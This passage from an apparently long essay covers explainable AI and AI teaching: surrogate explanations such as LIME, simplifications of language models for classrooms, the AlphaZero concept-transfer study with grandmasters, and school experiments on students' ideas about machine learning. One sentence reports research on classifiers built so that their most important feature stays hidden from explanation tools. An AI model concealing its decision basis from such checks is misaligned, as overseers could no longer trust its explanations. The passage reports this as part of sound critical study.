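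Páez concludes that a surrogate is a tool whose value depends on what a particular user can do with it. It must approximate the original model reasonably well, and tests must show that users can understand it. One of his examples is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model of diabetes risk. People answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. This is better evidence than the stroke rules he cited elsewhere because the tree, unlike those rules, is a surrogate. However, the experiment compared the tree with another readable model, not with no explanation.

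Páez's two conditions seem too weak. ProPublica's linear model could meet both and still mislead people about race. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a surrogate to reproduce the original model's output in every case observed so far, but a surrogate could do that and still rely on the wrong features. Páez also gives up on the truth too early. When several surrogates fit equally well, researchers can still test the original model by changing one feature at a time to find out which surrogate describes it correctly.

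### Sullivan's tests

Sullivan's framework sets a higher standard for simplifications, which can fail at any of four stages. Users first decide what the explanation is for. They then choose a kind of idealisation that suits this purpose, turn the standards for that kind into tests, and check how recipients understand the explanation.

She assumes that LIME and similar methods are meant to isolate the features that made a difference, and that they may distort only features that made none. She considers two main tests. The first requires the surrogate to give the same output as the model for every input. The tomato formula fails this test at 5 litres. In experiments by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method of this type reached only about 85% agreement with the model, and LIME often scored lower.

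The second test checks whether the features a surrogate treats as irrelevant are also irrelevant to the model. If they are, removing any combination of them from the input should leave the model's decision unchanged. Suppose LIME highlights only the round glass in the picture that a classifier labelled "astronaut". A researcher can grey out everything else, and if the label changes, LIME left out something that mattered. This test could expose ProPublica's mistake, because a surrogate that relies on race may ignore a feature that COMPAS uses.

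Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the second test directly, so her verdict that the leading methods fail is partly an inference. She expects them to do badly because Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose most important feature did not show up in explanations from LIME or SHAP, another attribution method. Her verdict also depends on what she assumes the methods are for, and she allows that a looser standard might suit an engineer who is only looking for faults.

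Counterfactual explanations have a different problem. It may be exactly true that a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more, but many other such statements are also true, and the right one to give her depends on the purpose. If she wants to know why the bank refused her, the main reason may be her age. If she wants advice, her age is useless because she can't change it, and the advice must also account for how one change affects another. A better-paid job, for example, might shorten her time with her current employer, which the model may count against her. Sullivan finds that most methods for giving such advice don't try to represent these connections, and that researchers often test the advice by asking whether people understand the model better, which is the wrong test for advice.

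One remedy she considers is to use several simplified models with different faults, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. This may help engineers, but several explanations at once can confuse other people.

### Three simplifications used in teaching

Teachers can also ask what a short statement about AI is for, what it distorts, and whether students can recognise the distortion. The answers depend on the class. Fleisher argues in *Idealization and Explainable AI* that an idealisation may suit one audience and not another.

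**"It predicts the next word"** is almost literally true, because a language model produces text by picking one likely token after another. This explanation helps students see why an answer can be fluent but false, and why the same question can get different answers.

The statement that a language model predicts the next word misleads students when they take it as an explanation of how the model makes that prediction. Even small models can match the quotation mark that opened a long string, using the quotation-mark circuit, and continue a repeated sequence of nonsense words, using induction heads. Students wouldn't expect either ability if they imagined something like the suggestions on a phone keyboard, based on which words usually follow the last one. The statement also leaves out part of training, since developers often train the model further by rewarding whole answers.

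A teacher who tells a class that a model predicts the next word could add that this describes the model's output, not how the model produces it. She could then have the class invent a sequence of nonsense words, repeat the first half, and predict what the model will write next before they try it. She should avoid saying that the model "just" predicts the next word, because "just" makes an incomplete statement false.

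The explanation that a model "learns like a brain" is partly right. Training changes the strength of connections between simple units, and it uses examples instead of written rules. But the comparison supports little more than Fleisher's description of the algorithms as "loosely inspired" by neurons.

Scientists also use the comparison in the opposite direction. *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's The Idealized Mind* gives the example of researchers who study an artificial network as an imaginary system to understand learning in the brain. These researchers know enough about both the network and the brain to keep track of the differences, unlike a twelve-year-old who knows little about either.

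A student may expect a classifier to learn what an astronaut is from two or three pictures, as a child might, and to know that an empty glass isn't one. A chatbot's weights stay fixed after training, so correcting it doesn't change them, though she may expect it to have learned from the correction by the next day. The correction affects later answers in the same conversation because it is part of the text the model receives. It is lost afterwards unless the program saves notes or the developer trains the model again.

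A teacher who compares a model to a brain can name the one way they are alike by saying that practice changes the strength of the model's connections. Students can then train a classifier on three photographs and see how badly it does, or correct a chatbot with its memory turned off and ask again in a new conversation. If there is no time for this, it would be better to drop the comparison and say that the program adjusts its numbers until it makes fewer mistakes. That explanation is nearly as short and leads to fewer false predictions.

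Whether it is true that a model "looks things up" depends on the system. A k-nearest-neighbours classifier does consult stored cases, and a chatbot with web search looks things up when it runs a search. A language model without a search tool has no list of facts to consult, though attention does something a little like looking up when it finds the relevant earlier words in a text.

The statement is useful for teaching students that a program's answers depend on material that people produced. But a student who applies it to a language model without search will expect every answer to have a source, and an empty result when there isn't one. The model produces probabilities for the next token either way, so it can cite a book that doesn't exist. The student will also expect the model to fail on any question whose answer was not in its training data. But the small network that learned modular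 addition from 30% of the possible questions answered nearly all the rest correctly.

A teacher can easily limit the statement "It looks things up" by adding "when search is on." The class can ask for three references with search on and three with it off, then try to find all six in a library catalogue. Without the condition, this is the most dangerous of the three statements, because it encourages students to trust the answers they most need to check.

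### Must the listener know that it is a simplification?

Sullivan thinks that the ideal gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to see where the idealisations are. Many people who receive explanations of AI lack this knowledge, so she wants the explanation itself to make its limits clear. Drayson makes a related point in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff holds that talk of representations in the brain is useful although it is neither true nor false. Drayson answers that such talk can guide people to a non-literal meaning only if they first understand it as literally false.

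A pupil who believes that the gas law is exactly true can still work out why a balloon swells, and Fleisher thinks it plausible that people who learn the law at school gain some understanding of gases. On his account, a listener can benefit from a simple model, or from one that isolates a single pattern, without knowing that it is idealised. But flagging works only if she recognises the false value as false. Otherwise she wrongly concludes that gas molecules don't attract one another.

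It seems that someone has to know where a simplification fails, but it doesn't have to be the listener if someone else chooses the questions. A physics teacher can set problems about balloons and leave out gases at high pressure. Someone teaching about AI has less control, because her students will use chatbots at home for purposes she hasn't thought of, so they need to know the limits themselves.

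A general warning won't help them much. If someone tells the gardener that her tomato formula is "only an approximation", she still doesn't know whether to doubt the part about water or the part about sun. She needs to hear that the formula is unreliable above 2 litres of water. Students who have learned that a chatbot "looks things up" likewise need to hear that, with search off, the books it recommends may not exist.

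## Teaching experts a concept found inside a model

Physics teachers can simplify the gas law for students because they know the fuller account, but nobody has such an account of how the best chess programs choose their moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from one such program and teach them to some of the world's strongest players. They posted a longer version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023, which includes more of the players' comments.

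Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts can nevertheless be read from its network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't yet have, mainly to improve human understanding of chess. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The concept of a beak, for example, helps people recognise birds.

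### Concepts as directions

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the result of the game. The search program uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and picks the most promising one. For any position, the activations in one layer of the network form a list of numbers, or vector, z. In each of the two layers the researchers searched, z has 16,384 entries.

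They represent a concept as another vector, v, of the same length. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each entry of v by the matching entry of z and add the products, which gives v·z. This assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so the method misses any concept that doesn't.

If the concept were already known, people could label positions that contain it. For unknown concepts, the researchers used AlphaZero's own choices instead. They compared the line of play that the search chose with one that it rejected as clearly worse. If a concept explains the choice, it should be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. They therefore solved this problem:

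minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T.

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activations at step t of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected line, and T is the number of steps compared. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes most entries zero. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a standard program can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than its neighbours.

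Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero, so a program also needs to require some minimum gap between the two lines. Suppose that the gap is 1 and the layer has only three neurons, with these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen line, step 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen line, step 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
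| Rejected line, step 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Only neuron 1 is more active in the chosen line at both steps. The smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), which gives the chosen line scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected line scores of 2 and 3.

Two lines of play differ in many ways, so a single comparison could easily produce a meaningless vector. The researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves, and required v to separate the chosen line from all of them. They also used only positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves, because those positions probably involved ideas AlphaZero had learned late.

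The researchers tested the method on themes that chess players already know, such as placing a knight on a square where pawns can't attack it. On average, the inequalities held for 92% of new examples of these themes in one of the two layers. When the researchers pushed the network's activations towards a theme's vector, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the network uses the vector and doesn't merely contain it. They report this second test only for the known themes.

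### Testing for teachability and novelty

Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues kept only those that passed two tests.

The first was whether a concept could be taught to another network. For each vector, they collected further positions that satisfied its inequalities, which they call prototypes. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one about the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes by reducing

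loss = Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x)),

where x is a training position and each π(x) is the list of probabilities that a network gives to the possible moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two lists are, and is zero when they are identical. The researchers then measured how often the student and teacher agreed on prototypes that the student had not seen:

overlap = positions where both prefer the same move ÷ all test positions.

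A weaker network may improve simply by copying a stronger one, so the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The student trained on the concept did much better on new examples of it. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This selection stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.

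The second test was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from human games. They then compared how well the activations from each set could be combined to rebuild the concept vector:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖².

The uᵢʰ are k basic directions in the activations from human games, and the uᵢᵃ are k directions from AlphaZero's games. The numbers βᵢ and γᵢ are the amounts of each direction that give the best fit, and ‖…‖² is the squared size of the remaining error. Suppose v is (3, 4) and k is 1. If the human direction is (1, 0), the best fit is (3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 16. If AlphaZero's direction is (0, 1), the best fit is (0, 4), which leaves a squared error of 9. The novelty is 16 − 9 = 7.

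The researchers kept a vector only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first stage. Out of 1,000 original vectors, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive "novelty" score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but people could still know the concept. A player may know an idea that seldom comes up in games. AlphaZero's network also processed the human positions, so the score doesn't directly measure how people understand them. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which may have given those games an advantage in the comparison.

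### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held a world championship title. The researchers reported the players' results anonymously. Each player studied three or four concepts that no other player studied, for a total of 13.

In the first phase, the players had two hours to choose a move in each of four positions per concept. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same positions together with the lines that AlphaZero's search had favoured. In the third, they had two hours to choose moves in four new positions per concept. Positions were randomly assigned to the first or third phase. The players worked at home, and nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

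Each player saw 24 to 32 different positions. The paper gives the number of puzzles as 36 to 48 because it counts the positions in the second phase twice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

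(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.)

In one of the positions, White is choosing a ninth move. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero moved the same bishop farther, to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by moving from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, and the position is the same as the grandmaster's except that Black's pawn is on h6, which weakens the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen, which beginners learn to count as 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, which together count as 6. White is better in the resulting position, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

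The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever and said that White could later use the pawn on h6 as a target for an advance. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four positions for the concept, but solved two of the four new ones. In one of the new positions, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forces a black rook into passive defence before White starts playing on the other side of the board.

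### Why the scores may have risen

Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and four people can show that such learning is possible. All four improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 correct answers per concept. The paper reports a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in an average) of 0.12, but with these results it must be at least about 0.3. The evidence that the scores rose by more than chance is therefore considerably weaker than the paper suggests.

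Even if the rise is real, the players may not have learned the concepts. Someone who has just studied a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves may start looking for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who already search for unexpected ideas. This is plausible, though the players still missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase. They may also have improved through practice with this kind of test.

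The researchers controlled for general improvement when they taught networks, but not when they taught people. A comparable experiment with people would have some players spend the hour studying AlphaZero's lines for positions unrelated to the concepts. Since each grandmaster studied different concepts, the researchers could also have tested each one on some concepts the others had studied, without recruiting more players.

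Such a comparison would also show whether it helped to look inside AlphaZero. The grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play, as they would with an ordinary chess program, and the concept vectors served only to select the positions. Perhaps an hour with any well-chosen set of AlphaZero's moves would have helped them just as much. Human Go players improved after DeepMind's AlphaGo introduced unfamiliar strategies, according to research cited in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), although they had only its play to learn from.

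### Choosing the same move

A player can choose AlphaZero's move without understanding the concept behind it. Tests of simulatability have a similar limitation, because a strong player will often predict a strong program's move just by finding the best one. In the bishop example, the grandmaster may have already known the old idea of provoking a weakness in the opponent's pawns and missed only the calculation that makes it work in that position. The correct answers in the third phase could also have come from careful calculation.

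The players' comments show that a player's choice of move does not always reflect how well they understand the concept. In the first phase, a grandmaster working on a concept that involved playing for space despite having fewer pieces or pawns found AlphaZero's move but overlooked a queen move that was part of the plan. In the third phase, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a reply that AlphaZero had evaluated as harmless. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the third phase and then chose another.

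A player can even understand a move and have good reason to reject it. In one endgame, AlphaZero forced a draw by advancing a pawn. A grandmaster agreed that the position was drawn but called the advance a bad practical choice, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake. AlphaZero learned by playing against an equally strong opponent, so its training did little to favor moves that are harder for a human opponent to answer. A player who followed the grandmaster's advice would have been marked wrong on this position.

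It's hard to tell whether anyone shared AlphaZero's concept when nobody can say exactly what it is. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop example as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They admit that this description may not be complete, and it would also fit a great deal of good chess. They also looked for statistical links between the new vectors and those for known concepts, and linked this one to gaining space and recapturing pieces. But in the 2023 version of the paper, 29% of all possible links between concepts were statistically significant, so a link does little to distinguish one concept from another.

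*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which a person judges whether the concept is present in a new position and researchers compare the answer with the model's own value. Grandmasters could sort a mixture of positions this way without choosing moves, so skill at finding the best move would help them less.

### What makes a concept teachable

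A concept is teachable if a learner can acquire it from examples and apply it to new cases, even without being able to put it into words. Whether a concept is teachable therefore depends on the learner. A concept that is easy to teach to another version of AlphaZero may be hard to teach to a person. All 13 concepts had passed the test with a network, but the grandmasters' scores did not rise for five of the concepts. Similarly, a beginner may be unable to learn a concept that a champion can learn from four examples.

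Nobody seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment with a control group. DeepMind does not share AlphaZero's code, but other researchers could try with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to that program.

The closest controlled study, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler game. In it, 1,155 paid participants chose routes through networks in which each step won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach much larger rewards later. The researchers randomly assigned people to 30 groups, each with five generations of players. In half of the groups, the first generation included three machine players that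 had discovered this strategy through practice. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, copied that player's moves, and then tried new networks.

In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 groups with machines, people learned it, and in 9 of those groups they were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Brinkmann and colleagues also asked the players to write down their strategy, and in each generation about 30% to 50% of those in the machine groups mentioned accepting losses. This is much better evidence that people can learn a machine's discovery from examples. But the discovery fits into one sentence, unlike AlphaZero's concepts, and the players learned it from the machines' moves without anyone studying the machines'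 internal workings.

New words might make harder concepts easier to teach. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) concludes from the grandmaster study that AlphaZero's concepts were "alien, but learnable", which is a stronger claim than the study supports. The paper proposes inventing words for such concepts, because familiar words encourage people to assume a model's idea is the same as their own.

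In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, using examples of some behaviour, such as giving incorrect answers. They then asked the model what the word meant. They checked a definition by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and seeing whether it produced the same behaviour. Some definitions worked even though they contained words that seemed unrelated to the behaviour, so a definition can work on a model without teaching a person anything.

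The definition of teachability also doesn't specify how different the new cases must be from the examples. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study covered only standard chess. It examines another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. A grandmaster who could use one of AlphaZero's concepts in Chess960 would have learned more than how to handle positions similar to the examples.

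## How students picture AI systems and what changes the picture

Students who first meet AI at school know far less about it than the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves knew about chess, but they usually have some ideas about it. When researchers asked children how a hand-held device could recognise a tennis stroke, one said it had a GPS inside, and another thought it could sense the air going in and calculate the speed. Teachers therefore have to change ideas that students already hold, and a few experiments have tried to measure whether they succeed.

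### Mental models and notional machines

*Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (2022) describes a mental model as a person's internal representation of a system. People use mental models to explain how a system works and to predict what it will do. Donald Norman observed in *Mental Models* (1983) that these models are incomplete and unstable, and that people are bad at "running" them to work out what a system would do. He added that the models are usually technically inaccurate, but that people keep adjusting them until they get workable results. After that, people have little reason to change them. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot looks up every answer may use it happily for years without revising that belief.

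A teacher has her own picture of the system, which she would like her students to adopt. Norman called this a conceptual model, which the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* describes as a tool devised for understanding or teaching a system. In computing education the usual term is "notional machine", originally defined as "the idealized model of the computer implied by the constructs of the programming language" (quoted in Worden, Song and Osera, 2023, *Notional Machine in Mathematics and Introductory Computer Science Courses*). *Notional Machines in Computing Education* points out that what a program does is not at all obvious from its text, which is why novices need a notional machine.

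Suppose a program has three lines: a = 5, then b = a, then a = 7. In the teacher's notional machine, the second line copies a number from one labelled box into another, so b is still 5 at the end. A student who thinks the second line ties b to a permanently will say b is 7. The whole class has heard about the boxes, but each student has her own mental model, and the teacher can discover it only by asking questions like this one, which students with different models answer differently.

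Students of machine learning need another notional machine. Whyte and colleagues use Shapiro and colleagues' distinction between the "classical logical computer", which follows rules that somebody wrote and can prove correct, and the "statistical model", which gets its behaviour from data and can only be tested to see how well it works. Students who have learned to program may expect every system to be of the first kind. In nine of the 84 school studies in the review, students went straight from rules they had written themselves to opaque models. Only two curricula had students do data work they could inspect before moving on to opaque models. Whyte and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on how students or their teachers form accurate mental models of data-driven systems.

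### What schools want students to know

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, published by the OECD and European Union in the summer of 2026, describes what students should learn about AI. The basic level includes knowing that AI is a non-human tool that produces outputs from patterns in data, and that some systems follow programmed rules while others learn patterns. At the advanced level, students should be able to explain how different systems work without attributing human traits to them, and to judge how a data set's size, features and biases affect a model. In one suggested lesson, pupils give sorting rules to a classmate playing a robot, then see what the "robot" does with a piece of rubbish that fits none of the rules. The framework will feed into PISA 2029, the OECD's international school assessment. According to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European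 Commission* (2026), PISA 2029 will cover media and AI literacy for the first time.

*AI in the Foundational Standards* (2026), from the American Computer Science Teachers Association (CSTA), organizes learning about AI by grade. Second-graders examine how data is used to train a model, third-graders investigate how a model can change when its training set grows, and fifth-graders train a model. Middle school students form hypotheses about how a model arrives at its predictions.

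Both documents cover training data in much more detail than what happens inside a model between input and output. Research on teaching has the same emphasis. Morales-Navarro and Kafai (2023), in *Unpacking Approaches to Learning and Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Education*, reviewed 72 studies. In 40, students built data sets and trained and tested models while the learning algorithm stayed hidden. Seven took the reverse approach, and the other 25 combined the two.

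### Teaching a device to recognise a circle

An experiment in *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?* (Hitron, Orlev and colleagues, 2019) helped establish this way of teaching. The researchers gave 30 children aged 10 to 13 a stick-like device with a motion sensor. A child could record gestures, label each one (as a "circle", for example), and press a button to train a classifier on a nearby laptop. When the child made a new gesture, the screen showed the label the classifier gave it.

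Hitron and colleagues divide this kind of machine learning into four steps: labelling data, extracting useful features from it, choosing a model, and evaluating the result. They let children do the first and last steps and hid the other two, which they considered harder for novices. They cite earlier work suggesting that seeing too many processes at once may overwhelm beginners. For the features, the researchers tried many combinations of the sensors' nine streams of numbers before finding that the rate of rotation worked best. For the model, they chose an algorithm that compares a new movement with the recorded ones as sequences in time.

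The children worked in one of three conditions. In the full condition, they alternated between labelling gestures and testing the result as often as they liked. In the labelling condition, they recorded and labelled gestures but never saw how well the device recognised new ones. In the evaluation condition, they tested a device that the researchers had already trained. The tasks were to recognise no movement, then a circle, then both a circle and a square.

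Before and after, each child tried a device that recognised a forehand or backhand tennis stroke and explained how it worked. She also explained a system from everyday life, either a speaker that recognises voices or a self-driving car that recognises obstacles. She scored one point for each of three things she mentioned: that the system needs many examples, that they must be varied, and that it also needs examples of what it should *not* recognise. These are the results for the ten children in the full condition:

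| What the child mentioned | Tennis, before | Tennis, after | Car or speaker, before | Car or speaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Varied examples | 0 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Counterexamples | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average score out of 3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The other two groups did not improve. In the labelling group, no child mentioned any of the three points when discussing tennis, before or after, and one child mentioned one point when discussing the car or speaker afterwards. In the evaluation group, the number of points mentioned fell from three to two for tennis and stayed at one for the other system. At the end, one child still thought the car had been "programmed to detect things like DNA and photosynthesis", roughly what someone who knows only about sensors and written rules might imagine.

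Hitron and colleagues conclude that children need both steps. The evaluation group is weak evidence for this, because the score counted remarks about training examples and those children had never seen any. The labelling group's result is more interesting, because they had recorded the examples themselves, yet hardly any of them mentioned examples when they explained another system. This may be because recording and labelling don't show children how the hidden algorithm behaves. It always picks one of the labels it has, so a device trained only on circles will call every movement a circle. A child can notice this as soon as she tries a different movement and looks at the screen, but not if she only records and labels.

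The experiment has two other weaknesses. When children got stuck, the researchers could give prepared hints, and one of these, "The device knows only what you trained it to know", is close to the lesson itself. The experiment also had no group that simply heard the three points from a teacher, as Hitron and colleagues acknowledge. Such a group might have scored just as well.

All ten children in the full condition could state the three points when they described their own activity, but only three mentioned counterexamples when they explained another system. In an interview at the end, eight thought of a suitable new use for machine learning, which is better evidence of understanding. One wanted to teach the device particular movements so that it could follow the different strokes in a swimming class. The other two groups did not have this interview, so the result can't be compared across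 groups.

### Training a language model for homework

Until recently, students could not train a language model on an ordinary laptop. Pope and Tedre (2026), in *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, made a browser program called the Little Language Machine that lets them do so. It runs a tiny but real transformer. One version has eight blocks and 4 million parameters and can process up to 128 tokens at a time.

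A student first chooses a text to train on, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, or supplies her own. An indicator shows whether the text is long enough for the model she has picked. An untrained model produces random characters. During training, the program displays the number of samples processed and the loss, and within minutes the output usually turns into fairly coherent text. The student can stop at any stage to prompt the model and compare its output with earlier output. The training text and the network's design stay the same during a run, and only the weights change. She can then start again with another text or a larger model to compare the results.

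Pope and Tedre set this as homework in a compulsory first-year computing course at a Finnish university, before the course had covered machine learning. The students chose data sets and models, trained the models, and wrote short reflections on what they saw. Before and after the homework, they answered the same two open questions about how and why language models sometimes produce text that is incorrect, implausible or nonsensical. In all, 162 students completed everything and agreed to take part in the study.

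The researchers sorted the answers by the kind of cause each student gave. Some students blamed the training data, the way the model works or the user's prompt. Others thought the model had searched the web badly, had mistranslated English results into Finnish, or lacked human intelligence. Students blamed the training data 62 times, up from 20, which Pope and Tedre report as a rise from 13% to 38% of students. Misconceptions, such as the ideas about searching and translating, fell from 37 mentions to 10.

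These are large changes for one piece of homework, but 100 of the 162 students did not blame the training data afterwards. One of the "misconceptions" is also sometimes right, since some chatbots do search the web.

### How much the homework explains

Pope and Tedre tested the rise in attributions to training data with a two-proportion z-test, which assumes that the two sets of answers come from different people. Here the same 162 students answered twice. A suitable test, McNemar's, looks only at the students who changed their answer. If b students started blaming the training data and c students stopped,

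z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

The paper's totals don't give b and c exactly, but they limit the possible values. The net gain was 42, so b − c = 42, and c can be at most 20, the number of students who blamed the data at first. If c is 0, z is 42/√42, or about 6.5. If c is 20, b is 62 and z is 42/√82, or about 4.6. These figures assume that each mention came from a different student. A z above 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance, so the conclusion that the answers changed still holds, even though the paper used the wrong test.

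It is much less clear why the students' answers changed. No comparison group answered the questions twice without training a model. Some students may have looked up the answer after the first test or talked to friends who had. Both tests also used the same questions, and the students had spent the time between tests choosing data sets, which gave them a strong hint about the answers the course staff wanted. The second test was part of the same one-week sequence, so we don't know whether the students would have given the same answers two months later.

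A further problem is that students often wrote that the data set was too small or the training too short. That explains why the Little Language Machine produces gibberish in its first minute, but it is a poor explanation of why a commercial chatbot, trained on an enormous amount of text, invents a book that doesn't exist. The model's predictive nature explains that better. Pope and Tedre put answers about prediction in a separate category, so a student who switched from such an answer to "the data set was too small" would have counted towards the rise.

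A better study could randomly assign half the class to do the homework a week before the other half, with everyone answering the questions in between. It would not need many more students. With about 80 in each half, a difference of 25 percentage points would be nearly four times its standard error. The waiting half should spend the same time on something related, such as prompting a finished model or reading a page about training. Otherwise the comparison would show only that an hour on language models is better than none. Whoever sorts the answers should not know which half wrote them. A second test some weeks later, with new questions, would show whether the change lasts.

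### Minds, robots and self-ratings

Other researchers have measured students' ideas about AI without asking for explanations. In *Unplugged Activities on Machine Learning and Their Evaluation Through Mental States Attribution*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2026) ran "unplugged" activities, which use no computers, with children aged 9 to 12 at a book fair and a science fair in Italy. The children first watched a video of a robot that cleared rubbish from the ocean and never mistook a fish for rubbish. They then answered 26 questions about the robot's AI, such as whether it could understand, by choosing "not at all", "a little" or "a lot".

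The children then spent about an hour on paper tasks. In one, they sorted cartoon fish into two classes and had to discover that only the combination of body colour and eye shape mattered. In another, they used a template to decide whether drawings of faces were smiling. The template rejected some faces that were obviously smiling and accepted others that weren't, so the children had to give the model's answer even when they disagreed. Then they filled in the questionnaire again.

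The average total for the 104 children who completed both forms hardly changed. Their scores rose only on the questions about learning, thinking, remembering, deciding and understanding, by a small 0.29 standard deviations. Scores for emotions, intentions, imagination and perception fell slightly, but none of these falls was statistically significant. Baldoni and colleagues' conclusion that the children became less inclined to humanise machines goes beyond their results.

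They interpret the rise as a sign of better understanding, because earlier research had linked knowing how a robot works with attributing more mental states to it. But the OECD and European Union's framework gives "AI understands" as an example of a misleading phrase that pupils should learn to correct, so it would count a child's move from "a little" to "a lot" on that question as a step backward. Her answer alone doesn't show which assessment is right, because she may mean that the robot sorts new objects by their likeness to earlier examples or that it knows what a fish is. The moderator had also just spent an hour explaining how a robot "learns", and some children may have just picked up the word.

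After the second questionnaire, each group trained the robot from the video together and discussed its mistakes. The children suggested, for instance, that it had thrown away a fish because the fish was similar in colour to much of the rubbish in the training examples. Remarks like this reveal more about a child's mental model than a rating does, but Baldoni and colleagues treated them only as encouraging feedback and did not score them.

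*Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics* (Sydora, Er and Muehlebach, 2026) describes a two-day course that showed students more of the process than Hitron and colleagues had. Students aged 12 to 17 built three robots, each using a simple algorithm they could follow on a screen. One robot measured a fruit's colour and length, plotted it as a point on a graph, and used the k-nearest-neighbours method to label it "apple" or "banana". The students could see which neighbours determined the label. They also measured an orange, which belonged to neither class, and gave some fruits false labels to see how the boundary between the classes moved.

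The evaluation was much weaker than the course. Fourteen students rated their knowledge from 1 to 5 before and after the course. Their average for k-nearest neighbours rose from 1.25 to 3.23, the largest gain for any topic. But a 3 meant having heard something about the topic without really understanding it, and a 4 meant having "a bit of intuition" for it, so the typical student still claimed little understanding. Like Pope and Tedre, Sydora and colleagues used a statistical test for independent groups, even though the same people answered both times. They had no comparison group or follow-up test, and they acknowledge that self-ratings may not match students' actual understanding.

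They also asked students to list three to five words they associated with AI. Afterwards, students no longer listed "danger" and had added words such as "rewards", "data" and "supervised learning". Students can learn such words without changing their mental models.

### Understanding or a new stock answer?

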